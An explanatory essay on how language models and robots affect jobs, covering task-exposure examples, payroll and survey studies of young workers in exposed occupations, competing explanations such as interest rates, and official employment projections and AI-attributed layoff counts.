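The nurse in the example spends 35% of a 12-hour shift, or 4.2 hours, on records and other desk work. If a language model halves that, it frees 2.1 hours. The hospital can let the nurse spend 27% more time on the rest of the job with the same patients, or it can keep the time per patient the same and use 17.5% fewer nursing hours. Its choice will depend on its budget and on how many patients are waiting for care.

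The effect on pay depends on which desk tasks the software takes over. If it only writes up what the nurse has observed and decided, the remaining work needs more expertise on average, which should support pay. If it also decides which symptoms need urgent attention, it removes an expert task, and less-trained staff could do more of the remaining work if the rules allowed it. Doctors already use AI for some of both. Two-thirds use at least one AI tool, mainly for dictating notes and supporting diagnosis, according to aleximas.

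The electrician spends 15% of the time on quotes and paperwork, or six hours of a 40-hour week. Halving those hours makes room for about 8% more jobs. Even if the paperwork disappeared, the electrician could do only about 18% more, because the wiring takes as long as before. A self-employed electrician with a waiting list would probably earn more, while one without enough customers would finish earlier. If every electrician in town saved the same time, competition could lead them to pass some of the gain on to customers.

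Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that US projections show growing demand for electricians through 2035, which makes extra work more likely than job losses. A larger threat to electricians' pay would be a model that finds faults from photographs and gives a less-trained worker instructions, because it would replace the expert part of the job without needing a robot.

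### First contact and full replacement

Automation can start to affect a job long before it replaces the worker, if it ever does. Nordqvist expects software to take over paperwork and planning in hands-on jobs long before robots can do the physical work. Unlike most indices, the rubric in *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) separates early effects from replacement for each task, with a score of 1 if technology only assists, 2 if it takes over a meaningful part of the task while people remain central, and 3 if it takes over most of the task.

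One job can reach the first stage before another but the second stage after it. In the invented example, language models alone affect 35% of the nurse's time but only 15% of the truck driver's, so the nurse's work changes more at first. If self-driving trucks then become reliable and affordable, automation covers 80% of the driver's job almost at once, but it still can't cover 60% of the nurse's time. The driver's job is then much closer to full replacement than the nurse's.

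Employers also have more reason to finish automating a job that has few tasks. Aleximas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. The firm saves the whole wage if that is the last task a person does, but it still needs the worker if 19 others remain. Long-haul truckers have few tasks besides driving, because other workers already do most of the loading and logistics. The essay therefore argues that people should worry more about trucking, which employs about 3 million drivers in the US, than about management consulting, even though consultants score higher for language exposure.

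The number of tasks in a job is a poor guide to how narrow the job is, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the work. One of the 20 or so tasks that O\*NET lists for an occupation may take up most of the week. How much time the main task takes and whether someone else could do the rest matter more. A driver who delivers furniture into people's homes is therefore harder to replace than one who drives between depots.

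A reader commenting on the essay points out that dependence between tasks could also make replacement sudden. Employers may have little reason to automate the last few tasks until they can automate all of them, so a worker could become steadily more valuable and then lose the job with little warning. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, too, firms may automate several tasks together even when the technology improves gradually. Rising pay after AI first reaches a job is therefore weak evidence that full replacement is far away.

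## What has happened to employment in exposed jobs

If language models have started to replace workers, employment should weaken first in the desk jobs at the top of the language rankings. Total employment in those jobs was still growing in mid-2026, but employers had become less likely to hire young people into them. Researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed to this change, because higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology affected many of the same jobs at about the same time.

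### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the GPT-4 version of beta, the task score that gives half credit for E2, and tracked employment in each fifth by age.

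Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and by 6% in the whole sample.

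The first version of the study, from August 2025, became known for a relative decline of 13%. That estimate also adjusted for changes at each firm, so the increase from 13% to 19% is partly due to a change in method. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the newer, simpler measure.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The rest comes from slower hiring rather than layoffs. Young workers left or lost exposed jobs less often than before, and that rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs.

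How people use AI also seems to matter. Employment of the youngest workers was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use of Claude in an occupation, and the difference shrank with age. Collaborative use was not linked to job losses among young workers, and it was linked to slightly higher employment among workers in their forties. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI plays a part in the job losses.

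Base pay changed little with exposure. That may be because employers rarely cut salaries quickly, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other scores: AIOE, its language and image versions, the 2018 index of suitability for machine learning, and Microsoft's Copilot measure. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 10% to 13% with each score. The decline therefore doesn't depend on one team's ratings, but because the results are similar, these data can't separate the effects of language models from those of image generators.

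### What national surveys find

ADP's clients are larger than typical US firms, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP data. The gap in the survey was only 2 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

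The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fell behind by 7 points in the ADP data but pulled ahead by 25 in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, 19% is not a reliable estimate of the effect in the whole economy.

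Unemployment has hardly changed. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic introduced observed exposure, the score based on actual use of Claude. In the same study, they used another government survey to compare the top-scoring quarter of workers with the 30% who scored zero. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have seen a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%.

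A fall in hiring might not show up in unemployment rates for exposed occupations. A graduate who can't find a first job may take a different kind of job, return to school or stop looking, and the survey has no previous occupation to record for someone who has never worked. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 2% a month started jobs in unexposed occupations, and that rate stayed steady. The rate for exposed occupations fell by an average of 14% from its 2022 level. This fall is barely statistically significant, and they found none among workers over 25.

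So the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither finds widespread job loss, and both find weaker hiring of young people, though the survey evidence for this is much less certain.

### The decline that started before ChatGPT

Employment in exposed jobs began to weaken too early for ChatGPT to be the only cause. Frank and colleagues estimated unemployment risk, roughly the chance that a worker in a given job family and state is claiming unemployment insurance, for each month from January 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed families usually have a much lower risk than those in seasonal work such as construction. But the risk in exposed families started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and levelled off after the launch. If AI had been the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as more people used it.

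Unemployment insurance claims leave out people who have never had a job, so the researchers also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They also got fewer of the better-paid jobs, which suggests the job market had weakened for graduates more generally.

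Frank and colleagues list several other possible causes:

- The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022.
- Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and their advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022.
- A US tax change that took effect in 2022 made firms spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years.
- Remote work changed which jobs firms gave to beginners.

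The two teams disagree most about interest rates. When Frank and colleagues let unemployment risk in exposed jobs respond differently to the Federal Reserve's rate, exposure had no significant additional effect after ChatGPT. The effect looked large when they left the interest rate out of the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead adjusted for estimates of how strongly each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates, which made almost no difference to their result. Occupations that are more sensitive to rates tend to be less exposed to language models. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed.

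The table gives their estimates of how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen behind employment in the least exposed fifth by June 2026.

| Occupational differences taken into account | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

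Both interest-rate tests have weaknesses. Rates rose just as chatbots were spreading, so Frank and colleagues may have attributed some of AI's effect to interest rates. The occupational estimates come from before 2020 and mostly cover goods-producing industries, so they may not reflect how the 2022 increases affected office work. But the employment gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone. The gap is also about the same without computing occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms, so neither the hiring boom nor the tax change can be the main cause.

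Education has the largest effect in the table, with two possible interpretations. A weak market for graduates, perhaps made worse by disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would reduce employment in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The graduate market can't be the whole explanation, because among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed gained them.

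The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022 the fall had roughly reversed the earlier gain, and nearly all of the remaining 17 points came afterwards.

Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that AI replaces beginners first. Frank and colleagues cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that job ads for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. They also cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even in workplaces where nearly everyone used chatbots.

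The evidence on new graduates' pay is more ambiguous. After ChatGPT launched, the salary advantage of starting in a more exposed occupation shrank by about 70%, though a model estimated these salaries from job titles and other details. After the launch, graduates also found their first jobs slightly faster if their courses had covered more of the skills that language models have. This would be surprising if AI had made those skills worthless, but the students chose their own courses and may have differed in other ways.

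### What a language index can't separate

The difficulty with education is part of a broader problem with language indices. Rai, who argued that AIOE mostly measures how cognitive a job is, also tested the widely cited pattern that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations began to diverge before ChatGPT, as if the scores had predicted AI's effects. The divergence nearly vanished when Rai controlled for cognitive content, but not when Rai controlled for how routine the work is.

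The result applies to both AIOE and the GPT-4 scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The modest links between Webb's patent-based score and wages don't reverse under the same control. Nobody has shown that the patent score measures exposure accurately either, so this difference doesn't make it a better measure of AI.

A study that uses only a language index can therefore mistake other differences between office and manual work for effects of AI. For example, employers can offshore many desk jobs but not roofing.

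Controlling for cognitive content reduces this problem because the study then compares jobs that make similar mental demands, but it also removes much of the variation in the exposure scores. AIOE's correlation with Rai's cognitive index is 0.85, so the control removes about 72% of the variation in AIOE scores (0.85² = 0.72). The correlation for the GPT-4 scores is 0.70, so the control removes about half of their variation.

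The control may also remove a real effect. If AI reduces wages in cognitive work because the work is cognitive, a comparison of equally cognitive jobs will miss most of the reduction. Rai's test shows the wage trend isn't good evidence of an effect of AI, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. Records of how much AI each firm uses would help more than another control, although firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in other ways too.

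### Industrial robots and local jobs

Research on physical work has an advantage because industrial robots are easier to count than chatbot uses. In the 2020 version of their study, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Both figures are within the ranges they reported in 2017.

They compared local areas rather than occupations. Industries in these areas had taken up robots at different rates between 1990 and 2007. Comparing areas can include indirect job losses. When a car plant replaces welders with robots, nearby restaurants may lose customers and cut staff, although no robot can do a waiter's job. Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations would miss this loss and even understate the harm to welders, because waiters would be in the comparison group.

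Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots still had an effect after accounting for imports and offshoring, which hurt some of the same areas. But Anthropic points out that studies of industrial robots have reached opposing conclusions about employment, even with decades of data.

The estimate also can't simply be applied to the jobs that rank highest on ROE. The robots in the study were mostly fixed machines in factories, whereas only a machine that can move around outdoors could take work from a roofer or a tree trimmer. So there is reasonable evidence that robots have replaced some factory workers, but we can infer little from it about construction.

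### How two sets of predictions fared

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared Frey and Osborne's old automation forecast with a newer AI measure, Microsoft's Copilot ranking. They matched 70 occupations from the top and bottom of the ranking to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated how employment and pay changed between 2019 and 2024.

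| Group | Change in employment | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: high risk | -3% | +26% |
| Frey and Osborne: moderate risk | -6% | +21% |
| Frey and Osborne: low risk | +8% | +22% |
| Copilot: highest scores | +4% | +22% |
| Copilot: lowest scores | -1% | +25% |

The pay figures are not adjusted for inflation, which was about 23% over the period, and the employment figures depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the jobs and which years they compared. These limits weaken the apparent findings that the 2013 forecast was fairly accurate and that the Copilot scores ranked jobs in the wrong order.

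The averages for the three risk groups count every occupation equally, however few people it employs. Employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%, more than in any other occupation on the list. Excluding that occupation, the average fall in employment in the high-risk group was about 6%, the same as in the moderate group.

Splitting the risk groups by Copilot score shows where the growth in the low-risk group came from. These averages come from the changes that Broady and colleagues report for each occupation, with the number of occupations in brackets:

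| | High risk in 2013 | Moderate risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Copilot score | -2% (15) | -1% (9) | +2% (12) |
| Low Copilot score | -3% (21) | -11% (9) | +27% (4) |

Four occupations account for most of the 8% growth in the low-risk group: prosthodontists (dentists who replace teeth), oral surgeons, ship engineers and supervisors of firefighters. The 12 desk jobs that Frey and Osborne considered safe grew by only 2% on average. Some of the groups contain too few occupations for the table to show which forecast was better.

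The choice of years matters even more. Jobs with low Copilot scores lost almost 10% of their workers in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much in-person work, and had not fully recovered by 2024. But between 2022 and 2024 their employment grew by 5.7%, compared with roughly 2% for jobs with high scores, so the order reverses if the comparison starts in 2022. The reversal may be an early effect of generative AI or the end of the recovery in manual and service work.

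Employment changes vary widely among jobs within each group. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers and 47% among switchboard operators but rose by 9% among technical writers, although all three jobs score high on both measures. Automated phone systems and changes in how companies reach customers were reducing employment in the first two jobs long before chatbots. Employment rose by 5% among roofers but fell by 42% among roofers' helpers, and robots are unlikely to have caused that drop.

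### Official projections to 2035

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects employment to fall in office work, but not in every highly exposed job. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035. Office and administrative support is expected to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, the largest loss of any job family, according to TechInformed. BLS attributes part of this loss to automation and AI.

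| Occupation | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Cashiers | -6.5% |
| General office clerks | -6.0% |
| Customer service representatives | -5.3% |
| Web developers | nearly +4% |

BLS puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its "very high" AI exposure category. Demand may explain why its projections for them differ. Businesses may order better websites if websites become cheaper, but few customers will complain more because complaints are cheaper to answer. Cashiers have the largest projected loss, 200,600 jobs, probably more because of self-checkout and online shopping than because of language models.

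These projections are assumptions about the future, so they can't confirm that exposure reduces employment. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau generally assumes technology will advance at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. Its staff use exposure estimates to decide which occupations to study for these adjustments. Massenkoff and McCrory found that, in an earlier set of projections, projected growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in observed exposure. This link only weakly supports an exposure score if the forecasters consulted similar scores.

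The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) may be underestimating job losses in customer service. It projects a loss of 141,800 jobs over ten years, but its survey of employers recorded a fall of 130,180 in the year to May 2025, as the Daily Herald reported. The two figures come from different BLS programmes, and one year can be unusual. Companies may also have moved some calls to call centres abroad, so AI may not account for all the lost jobs.

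BLS projects the largest job gains in care, with 847,300 more jobs for home health and personal care aides, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). An ageing population explains much of that growth, which would probably occur with or without AI.

### Layoffs blamed on AI and jobs building data centres

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. They also estimated that construction related to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the first counts announced layoffs and the second estimates jobs above a trend.

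The layoff count could be too high or too low. It could be too high because executives may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales or overhiring during the pandemic. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI investment, without AI taking over any of the work. The count could be too low because it leaves out vacancies that companies never fill. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the payroll data suggest, the layoff count misses most of its effect. In June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

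The monthly numbers also change too quickly to be a good measure of what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. AI didn't become less capable between those months, so the drop probably occurred because a few large announcements dominated the total or because companies changed the reasons they gave.

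Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. These jobs rank high for exposure to language models or image generation, and none depends on robots. But offshoring and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are plausible alternative explanations for the declines in customer service and technology.

Older workers who lose a job may have more trouble than the payroll data suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that their searches for new work last about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the decline in hiring of young people, since experienced workers can be less likely to lose a job but slower to find another.

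For now, AI is increasing demand for some of the workers who rank highest for robot exposure. Electricians and other construction workers are building the data centres that language models run on, though these jobs will last only as long as the construction does. The boom raises employment in jobs that researchers use as an unexposed comparison group, so jobs exposed to language models look worse by comparison even if office employment doesn't change. The distortion is probably small, because the 319,000 jobs involved are only about 0.2% of US employment.
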